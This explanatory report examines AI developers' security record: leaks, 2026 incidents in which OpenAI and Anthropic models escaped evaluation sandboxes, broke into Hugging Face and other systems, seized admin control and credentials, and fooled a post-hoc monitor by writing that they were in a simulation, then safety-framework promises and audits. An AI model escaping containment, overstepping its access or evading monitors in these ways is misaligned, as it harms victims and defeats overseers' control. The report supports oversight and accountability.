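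The other common factor is exposed keys, which featured at xAI, at DeepSeek and in the contractors' case. Most of these incidents required little skill. The method used in the forum intrusion is unknown, but in the other cases outsiders mostly needed patience, a working login or a search of public code. This is awkward for labs that claim to keep out organised criminals, although those claims usually did not cover the systems involved.

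Former staff blame haste for some of this. David Robinson, who oversaw transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until September 2026, said that time pressure had made it hard for the company to be careful enough. He thought security had improved but the pressure remained. The cloud providers' mistakes look different from the labs'. Microsoft's worst incidents involved an old key and a forgotten account, while the labs' mostly involved new systems, new suppliers and people who had only recently got access.

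Outsiders were the first to notice more than half of the labs' incidents, compared with two of the six at the cloud providers. The labs might have worse monitoring, but incidents that outsiders find are also more likely to become public, because outsiders often publish the security holes they find, while a company that finds its own may keep quiet. Meta's leak also could be noticed without any monitoring.

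The incident counts are much too small to rank the labs against each other. If two labs had equally good security, were equally open about incidents and had six known incidents between them, chance alone would produce a split of five to one or worse about 22 per cent of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have three each, and those totals depend on choices such as whether to count an invited test or treat the two Mythos accounts as separate cases. Anthropic's incidents are all from 2026, the year it began publishing Risk Reports, ran a bug bounty that let outsiders into its network, and had a model that people made some effort to reach. Those circumstances could explain the timing even if its security did not get worse.

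## How developers responded when their own models broke into other organisations

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' systems, mostly during hacking tests. Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a new model is. They switch off the safeguards that would normally make it refuse, give it a hacking exercise, and are supposed to keep it in a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from the internet. No outside attacker took part, so these incidents should be counted separately from the intrusions and leaks described so far. They are more useful as evidence of how developers behave when something goes wrong.

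### From break-in to disclosure

The best-documented break-in was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in the software around their sandbox, reached the internet and looked for the answers to their test. They got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face's own monitoring flagged the intrusion, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last recorded action to 13 July, after staff had cut network access. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it didn't yet know whose model was responsible.

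OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's research systems led staff to stop the hacking test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because its intruder had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its role the next day.

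That announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own test records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the two victims the company managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

The table gives a range where only the month of an event is public.

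| Incident | Began | Discovered | Time undetected | Disclosed | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | By Hugging Face, 13 July at the latest; traced by OpenAI, 20 July | At most two and a half days; nine days until OpenAI knew | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July to the victim and 21 July to the public | About three days for Hugging Face; one day for OpenAI |
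| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | August | One to three months | To the government, 10 September | 10 to 40 days |
| Anthropic: first three | April for the earliest | 24 July | About three months for the earliest | To victims, 27 July; to the public, 30 July | Three days to victims, six to the public |
| Anthropic: a fourth | January | August | Six to eight months | By 10 September | Under six weeks |
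| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Unknown |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | About 19 September, after a press report | Unknown |

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both contacted victims within three days of understanding what had happened. OpenAI was slower to contact Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, even though it already had a major investigation under way. It may have needed the time to confirm what the model had done, but the government couldn't protect the system until it knew about the problem.

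Based on the known dates, Google's case is the hardest to excuse. If it discovered the incident in May, it did not disclose it publicly for nearly four months, during which three competitors disclosed theirs. If it learned of the incident only when journalists asked, it disclosed it promptly, but its detection was very poor.

### The warnings OpenAI had before July

OpenAI's one-day delay looks less impressive given what its staff had already seen. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving each other messages on an internal software server and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

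On 4 July the agents used the server so heavily that it failed. The next day, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the server, blocked the route to the internet that they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents got back onto the internet by another route early on 8 July. The leaders handling the failure hadn't understood the significance of the messages.

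About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The monitoring produced alerts, but staff treated each one as an isolated fault, much as Microsoft had treated the flaw behind Storm-0558.

On 26 August, OpenAI also revealed that agents had used exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create files on the platform on 26 May. It found no connection with the July break-in. OpenAI doesn't say when it learned of the May incident, so we can't calculate how long it took to disclose it.

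### What Anthropic missed the first time

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had checked only a sample of the records afterwards. If it had checked a random tenth of these runs and recognised every break-in it saw, it would have had a 47 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six.

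The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic had overlooked a batch of records from tests with internet access, and found them in August while gathering material for METR's planned review of the incidents. The records included the fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious as the four.

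Anthropic revised other parts of its account too. In July it said that one model had obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. It later said that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had also described the incidents as mainly operational failures, in which the models believed they were attacking a simulation. It now thinks the models ignored considerable evidence to the contrary, and admits it shouldn't have relied so much on what they said they believed.

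These corrections are substantial, but Anthropic made them within about six weeks. Microsoft took six months to correct its explanation of the stolen signing key. Since Anthropic's first account needed correcting, the other first accounts in the table, including Meta's and Google's, may have similar gaps.

### Irregular's part in the incidents

All four Anthropic break-ins started in tests built by one contractor, which Anthropic named in July as the security company Irregular. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one test, the made-up company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, and Claude attacked the real company.

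OpenAI and Meta reportedly also had incidents involving Irregular, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's four cases as a supply-chain problem rather than four independent failures by models. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described its Irregular incident as separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

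If one contractor's mistake affected three developers, the three sets of incidents are not three separate pieces of evidence that the developers are careless. But Anthropic could have tested the connection itself before any run, and it used the contractor's tests from January to July without noticing the mistake. Anthropic accepts that both it and the contractor, Irregular, should have validated the environment and read the logs more thoroughly, and says it is treating the repairs as though it alone were responsible. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the review and opened its own investigation.

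Irregular's chief executive helped to write RAND's scale for grading developers, yet the company didn't notice that its own test environment was open. This suggests that developers should check an expert contractor's work as they would anyone else's, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

But a shared contractor can't explain all of the incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

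### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running on 20 July and cut most outgoing connections from the systems that had hosted it. Withdrawing the model mainly responsible took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but found another copy in use on 29 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The company moved staff to security and safety work too, but did not say how many. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the post on 26 August.

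OpenAI also changed who has to act on a warning. Automated monitors now read the reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The response to the June alert might have been different under that rule, if the monitor had classed the alert as severe enough.

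Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. It also paused some riskier training for several weeks, and had resumed most of it by the end of August. It built a filter that blocks a model's attempts to leave its sandbox and alerts a person. Outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced safeguards now have to confirm that the sandbox is sealed, tell the model what it may attack, and watch the test run. Anthropic also reassigned engineers to security, but as part of an effort it had begun in April, not in response to these incidents.

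The companies' evidence that the new measures work comes mostly from replaying the incidents. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from that incident, so a different escape would be a better test.

Anthropic reported that, in its own replay, its new live filters reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads records afterwards missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the break-in as causing no real harm. Sandboxes still need to contain the newer models, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time in a simulated version of the same test, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

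### How much outsiders could examine

OpenAI allowed two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they worked there for six days in total and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37.

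OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July, according to Fortune, although Wijk and colleagues' online version gives 26 June to 13 July. Neither period covers the first sighting in May or the days when OpenAI traced the break-in to itself. The investigators also concentrated on what the agents did, not on how OpenAI's staff responded. So the best evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but nobody outside the company has shown that the list is complete.

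A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American accident investigators get. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases across the industry, which is narrower than placing evaluators permanently inside the companies.

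### Whether a leaky sandbox means weak protection for weights

Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that many people in cybersecurity would regard the safeguards as "sloppy". He said an ordinary security company that made such mistakes could face lawsuits and regulators. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, called the two companies' conduct "negligence" because neither had initially detected the break-ins itself.

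At Anthropic, isolating tests and protecting weights are mostly separate jobs, done by different systems. Its tests ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and the models got out through a connection that was already open. They never encountered the hardware keys, second approvals or egress limits that protect Claude's weights. The break-ins are still evidence of how well Anthropic supervises its contractors and reads its logs, which also matters for protecting weights because many outside companies host them.

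The reply is weaker for OpenAI. Its agents escaped into its own research environment, and between 13 and 19 July they turned to its internal networks. They gained administrator control of a research cluster and obtained access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. OpenAI says customer data and products were unaffected, but its summary includes no similar assurance about model weights. A human spy with the same access would have been well placed to look for a way to reach the weights.

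The incident also tested a control that OpenAI had advertised in 2024, which blocks outgoing connections except to approved destinations. The agents got around the block on their sandbox by going through a service that was allowed to connect. OpenAI may keep its model weights behind stricter barriers than it used for the tests, but anyone relying on such a control has to consider what an intruder could do through the approved destinations.

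In OpenAI's defence, the agents were unusually capable intruders that started with a foothold inside the company and found several previously unknown flaws. RAND expects a developer to withstand that sort of attacker only at SL4, so the failure is consistent with the reported grade of SL3 or just below. The alert that finally exposed the agents concerned OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face, so OpenAI was at least watching its own infrastructure more closely than its models' activity outside.

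But six days passed between the agents' theft of a signing key on 13 July and that alert. Under an egress limit of 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who had compressed 2 terabytes of weights fourfold could copy them out in five days, so a limit of that size would not have delayed the theft until the alert. Nothing indicates that the agents tried this or that the cluster had a route to the weights.

### Whether owning up should raise trust

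Disclosure is better evidence of openness when a company could have kept quiet, and Anthropic probably could have, at least for a while. The victims it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, and the evidence was in its own records. OpenAI had less choice about Hugging Face, which had already reported the matter to law enforcement and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI's admissions about May and June are better evidence of openness. So is its update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026), which added four accounts that the models had accessed on other services.

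Prompt disclosure is a reason to trust what a company says about the incidents it finds, but not a reason to think it finds most of them. These disclosures suggest that it doesn't. Suppose an observer had assumed that a lab detected half of its serious incidents and disclosed 40 per cent of those, so that 20 per cent became public. After the summer, the observer might reasonably raise the disclosure figure to 80 per cent and cut the detection figure to 25 per cent. The public share would still be 20 per cent, so the lab's lack of any known weight theft would be exactly as reassuring as before.

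But ranking Anthropic below a developer that has announced nothing would be a mistake. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official quoted by Gallagher and colleagues, pointed out that Anthropic found its incidents because it looked. A developer that never searched its test records would have had nothing to disclose, and Anthropic urged other labs to do similar reviews. If another developer has reported no incidents, that is therefore little evidence that it had none, unless it also says which records it searched and how.

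## Whether companies have kept their security promises

Developers also make security promises before anything has gone wrong. Keeping a promise should raise our trust in a company and breaking one should lower it, by an amount that depends on what the company promised. Suppose a company promises "appropriate" security, and 99 per cent of secure companies and 95 per cent of insecure ones could plausibly claim to have kept that promise. A secure company is then only 1.04 times as likely as an insecure one to be able to make the claim, so the claim should barely raise our trust.

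Suppose a company promises that no employee acting alone can copy the model weights, and lets outsiders test this. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of secure companies and 30 per cent of insecure ones would pass. A pass would then be evidence that the company is secure, because secure companies are three times as likely to pass. A failure would be stronger evidence that it is insecure, because insecure companies are seven times as likely to fail. However, most real promises about model weights are closer to "appropriate security" than to a rule that outsiders can test.

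### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One was to treat model weights as core intellectual property, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

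*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they had followed up on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. The three indicators about model weights covered whether the company controlled access to them, kept them in a secure environment and ran a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company, and had to support each score with a quotation from something the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

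Companies did worse on securing model weights than on any other commitment. They averaged 17 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent across all indicators, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. The researchers credited Anthropic with an insider-threat programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft with access controls and a secure research environment. The scores are slightly uncertain because the researchers write that no company got full marks, but their table gives full marks to Palantir. Counting Palantir's score would raise the average to 23 per cent and leave ten companies at zero.

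The bigger problem is that the scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that it might have a good reason not to publish, because details can help a thief. A high score can also mislead. Microsoft tied for first place on evidence up to the end of 2024, the year in which the Cyber Safety Review Board called its security culture inadequate. The Board was not examining how Microsoft protected model weights, so both judgements could be right, but a customer who saw only the score would have missed the Board's criticism.

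Much of OpenAI's score may come from its June 2024 post about its research systems, which the researchers cite. If so, OpenAI would have scored lower before publishing the post, even with the same defences. Some of the zeros also mean little, because several signatories largely don't develop their own models.

At least one company met each indicator, so the researchers reasonably argue that companies citing a need for secrecy could probably have disclosed as much without harm. Telling the public that an insider-threat programme exists, for example, gives a thief very little help.

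Nobody outside the companies can tell which signatories kept their promise to protect model weights, because the White House did not define how much protection was enough or require the companies to show what they had done.

### The security clauses in safety frameworks

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Nineteen months later, six of the 16, including IBM, Mistral and Samsung, were missing from the list of published frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

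The table compares seven developers' security clauses. The entry for Anthropic uses the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the others use wording METR collected in December 2025. The exceptions for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from AI Lab Watch, a critic of the labs' safety policies.

| Developer | What triggers the protection | Whom it should stop | Room for exceptions |
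|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Criminals, activists and corporate spies | Excludes states that target it and insiders with access; "Specifics may change" if protection stays as strong |
| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | No attacker named | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them |
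| Google DeepMind | A "Critical Capability Level", such as speeding up AI research | Whoever RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 would stop, depending on the capability | Calls its measures "recommendations for the industry collectively" |
| Meta | High or critical risk of enabling a catastrophe | No attacker named, only "hacking or exfiltration" | At critical risk, whatever is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
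| Microsoft | High or critical risk in weapons, hacking or autonomy | At high risk, "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | Had not settled its measures for critical risk |
| Amazon | A "Critical Capability Threshold" in weapons, hacking or AI research | No attacker named, only "unauthorized access to model weights" | Chooses the measures once a model crosses the threshold |
| xAI | None, since xAI says the protection is already in place | "a motivated non-state actor" | Covers only "critical model information" |

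Microsoft's written promise about insiders covers more than Anthropic's, because it does not exclude staff who work with the weights. Microsoft also gives examples of what it would do at high risk, such as encrypting the weights and hiring outsiders to try to steal them.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, so an inspector could test whether it meets a given level. But it recommends, rather than promises, SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research, and says the whole field must adopt that level. It could therefore stay at SL3 if its rivals did, without breaking a promise.

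Meta limits its security duty to what is "commercially practicable" for models at critical risk, where theft would do the most harm, but not for models at high risk. But it also promised to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk.

OpenAI lists security practices, such as access management and several layers of defence, without saying what kind of attacker they should stop. AI Lab Watch thinks they amount to SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI also promises to publish summaries of its security audit findings, and outsiders could check whether it does. AI Lab Watch considers the wording vague and says that OpenAI has ignored similar commitments in the past.

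OpenAI can use its exception only if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition may set a very low minimum, since OpenAI could meet it at SL2 if the rival were at SL1. OpenAI would also find it hard to confirm a rival's security because, according to AI Lab Watch, companies can't easily demonstrate their security level even when they want to.

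Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several of the 12 developers they studied measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards. They also found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

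A developer also mostly decides for itself whether its model has reached the threshold that triggers a security promise. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic itself worried it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have required very expensive security or even a pause.

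### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's promise was more specific than most, so critics could more easily notice when it changed. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, a model that needed ASL-3 security had to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal its weights. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised the policy so that this requirement no longer covered insiders who have or can request access to the weights.

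AI Lab Watch argues that this probably excludes a lot of people, and that many outside attackers can get in by hacking one of them. Suppose 300 employees could request access, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of losing control of their account in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would lose control is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. An attacker would still have to get past the other controls, such as the second approval. Anthropic could also answer that its promise still covers a criminal gang that uses a stolen account.

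AI Lab Watch says that Anthropic added the exclusion "at the last minute", presumably because it had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version. That motive is inferred, and the timing also fits a more innocent explanation, since a company may discover how hard a rule is to meet only when it tries to comply. That is also when it has the most to gain from relaxing the rule. Holden Karnofsky, who led the next major revision, has stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, according to Williams and Freund.

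Whatever the motive for the change, Anthropic's claim to have met the standard refers to the version it had written that month. Meeting that version is weaker evidence of security than meeting the earlier one would have been.

### What version 3 did to the security commitments

Anthropic's reasons for its larger revision are better documented. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and the company described it as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026).

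Anthropic's earlier policy included a future ASL-4 standard that would protect model weights from state-level attackers. The standard would have applied once Anthropic's models could dramatically accelerate AI research, though Anthropic had never worked out the details. In version 3, the equivalent protection, RAND's SL4, became a recommendation for the whole industry. Version 3 retained Anthropic's promise to maintain at least ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but dropped language implying that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable.

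Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on every leading developer, so a careful company that paused to build better defences could let less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic believes the careful company would then lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Karnofsky also argued that some higher standards, such as SL5, are not currently possible.

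Anthropic's old promise to pause was always conditional. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund think many people nevertheless took the promise as binding, and they fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

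Anthropic's old policy set a high standard, with an exception that let the company lower it if rivals did less. The new policy starts from a lower standard, which Anthropic raises if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might produce the same security if every rival stayed at SL3. But to use the old exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government for regulation. It no longer needs an exception, although its Risk Reports are supposed to explain why it decided to proceed.

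Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. As of version 3.4, the policy still separates what Anthropic promises to do from what it thinks the industry needs. Anthropic says that developers would probably need security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. For its own models of this kind, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which seems to fall between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic could therefore keep every promise with such a model and still fall well short of its own recommendation.

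In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets out security plans for models that can automate AI research. It plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from insiders. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments".

Two of the additions do strengthen the policy. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can do so at comparable cost. It also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and its February and August reports suggest it has kept to that schedule so far.

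### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so the reviewers may have judged the changes more harshly than others would.

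This finding is about pausing, so it doesn't show that OpenAI or Google DeepMind also weakened the clauses on protecting weights. But a promise to pause until security is good enough gives a company a strong reason to finish the security work, and that reason disappears if the company can continue anyway.

Stelling and colleagues also found cases in which developers had weakened commitments "without clear justification". They note that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat when a company doesn't publish a list of its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic lists its revisions by date, which makes them easier to criticise than a competitor's unrecorded changes.

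### Bending under competition or correcting early mistakes

Critics can read this history as proof that companies keep security promises only while they are inexpensive to keep. While Anthropic's earlier policy was still in force, AI Lab Watch predicted that companies would probably abandon their current plans because strong security is expensive. It also doubted that Anthropic was on course to protect its weights from states by 2027. The prediction came true for Anthropic with version 3 of its policy. Critics attribute the change to competition, which Anthropic also gives as its main reason.

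The more sympathetic reading is that companies wrote these rules before anyone knew what they would require. Williams and Freund were mostly negative about version 3 at first, but came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow. They argue that if Anthropic had used the old exception instead, it would have been tempted to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still think it could have made more binding promises, for instance on minimum spending for its safety goals.

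AI Lab Watch wanted companies to say what security would be right if they faced no competition, and to admit when they fell short of it. Anthropic now does part of this by publishing its recommendations beside its plans. AI Lab Watch would probably still object that SL4 is too low, because it thinks AI that can greatly speed up research calls for SL5.

Anthropic could be candid about a rule it had got wrong and still be giving way to competition, but some evidence would favour one reading over the other.

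The timing of a rule change is one clue to its motive, because a company has less to gain from correcting a rule well before it applies than from doing so as it takes effect. The insider exclusion looks bad by this measure because Anthropic made it in the month the standard took effect. Version 3 looks better because the stronger security requirement did not yet apply, although Anthropic could probably see it coming.

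How much notice a company gives before changing a promise also matters. Anthropic explained version 3 at length but announced it on the day it took effect, so outsiders had little chance to object beforehand. A company could instead publish a draft a few months early, mark each clause it plans to weaken, and say whether it could have met the old version.

An outside reviewer could help most with that last question. Someone who had seen both the old standard and Anthropic's controls in April 2025 could have said whether the company was about to miss its target. Version 3 provides for a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic follows its main procedures, which is useful but wouldn't answer that question.

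If companies' early security rules were as likely to be too lax as too strict, honest corrections should sometimes tighten them. Anthropic's two best-known changes to its security commitments both loosened them, but that would happen by chance one time in four, so it is weak evidence that the changes weren't honest corrections. Companies can also improve their security without changing their commitments, so the revisions may not show all the tightening.

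On this evidence, the insider exclusion should lower our trust in Anthropic's security promises more than version 3 should. Neither is evidence that Anthropic's defences got worse, and Williams and Freund stress that version 3 did not lower any existing safeguards. But we can now rely less on a forecast of how strong the defences would be when models became more dangerous.

### Companies that promise little or nothing

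Counting broken or weakened promises would favor companies that made none. DeepSeek, for example, does not appear on METR's list of published frameworks, so it would rank above Anthropic, even though it left a database of users' chats open to anyone on the internet. Such a count would also reward vague promises, and California law adds to the incentive to be vague by allowing fines for developers that violate their own frameworks.

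It is fairer to compare what each company still promises after its revisions. Anthropic names the attackers it intends to stop and those it doesn't, and Microsoft at least names cybercriminals and insiders. In the wording METR collected, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon name no attackers, so a successful theft might not prove that they had broken their promises.

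## Whether certificates, scorecards and audits let outsiders rank security

Customers and regulators who can't test a developer's promises often rely on outside judgements such as an auditor's certificate or a published grade. Some specialists think these can't produce a fair ranking, because the people making them rarely see the systems that matter. Brundage and colleagues argue this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would get more work if companies agreed, but their reasons don't depend on that.

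### Why public information may mislead

Companies choose which test results to publish, so an outsider reading a favourable one usually can't tell whether the company softened or withheld others. Suppose a company with weak security hires three teams to try to reach its model weights, and each has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one team fails is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. The company can then publish that team's report and withhold the others. A company with strong security, where each team has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, would almost always have such a report too. The strong company is only about 1.3 times as likely as the weak one to have a favourable report, so seeing one does little to distinguish them. If both companies had agreed beforehand to publish the result of a single test, the strong one would be 2.25 times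 as likely to report a failed attack (90 per cent against 40 per cent).

An accurate audit can also give buyers a false impression of a developer's security if it covers only the public service. The developer may guard that service well, with login checks and abuse monitoring, but leave its training machines, code and stored weights much more exposed. For example, an audit of ChatGPT in early 2023 would probably not have covered the internal forum from which a hacker copied OpenAI's design details.

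Brundage and colleagues describe other ways this can happen. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and copies in customers' data centres, so the famous model may be the best protected. The company may change a setting the week after the audit. Two parts that look acceptable separately may be dangerous together, as with Microsoft's old signing key and the flaw that let that key open business email.

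They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including who makes security decisions and how it uses its computers. If a company can't account for its computing power, it may be hiding a training run, or it may not know what its own staff are doing.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas RAND's levels grade how strong an attacker the defences can stop. A high AAL therefore doesn't mean that a company is secure, because an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that its security is terrible.

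At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks on one system. The team can query several versions of the model, read some internal documents and interview key staff, but it takes most of what the company says on trust. It should notice a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documentation. It could read a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, but it would probably not find out if engineers were ignoring that rule. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits of this kind.

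An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They sample logs, read records of past incidents and decisions, interview people across the company and repeat some of its internal tests. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks should expose sloppiness, selective reporting and basic failures of security controls. They could still miss a problem in a system the auditors did not sample, or a determined attempt to deceive them. METR and Redwood had some of this access at OpenAI, but only for six days.

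At AAL-3, several audit organisations stay for years and can examine any system or decision. They directly verify all the important security procedures, and automated monitoring alerts them to changes. Someone other than the company has to pay them. The auditors should catch most concealment, but could be fooled if someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment or the hardware.

AAL-4 is for people who assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Auditors would use logs that reveal tampering, inspect buildings without warning, and take sample chips apart to look for hidden changes. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting theft or undeclared computers. The idea comes partly from arms control, and the paper suggests using such audits to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

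| Level | Length | Estimated cost | When it could be ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

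The last two dates assume heavy investment, and the costs are rough guesses. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. A million dollars is just over 1 per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4, so cost is probably not what stops the leading companies from commissioning an AAL-2 audit.

### What certificates examine

The most common outside evidence is an attestation. SOC 2 is an American accounting standard for companies that handle customers' data. The company describes the system it wants assessed and the controls it uses, and an accounting firm checks those controls against general criteria. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked, usually over several months to a year.

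The accountants check samples. Suppose staff handled 5,000 requests for access in a year and skipped the second approval in 1 per cent of them. An accountant who checked 25 random requests would have a 78 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. The organisation decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks and explains which of the standard's controls it applies. An accredited certifier then checks that this process exists and that staff follow it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks each year.

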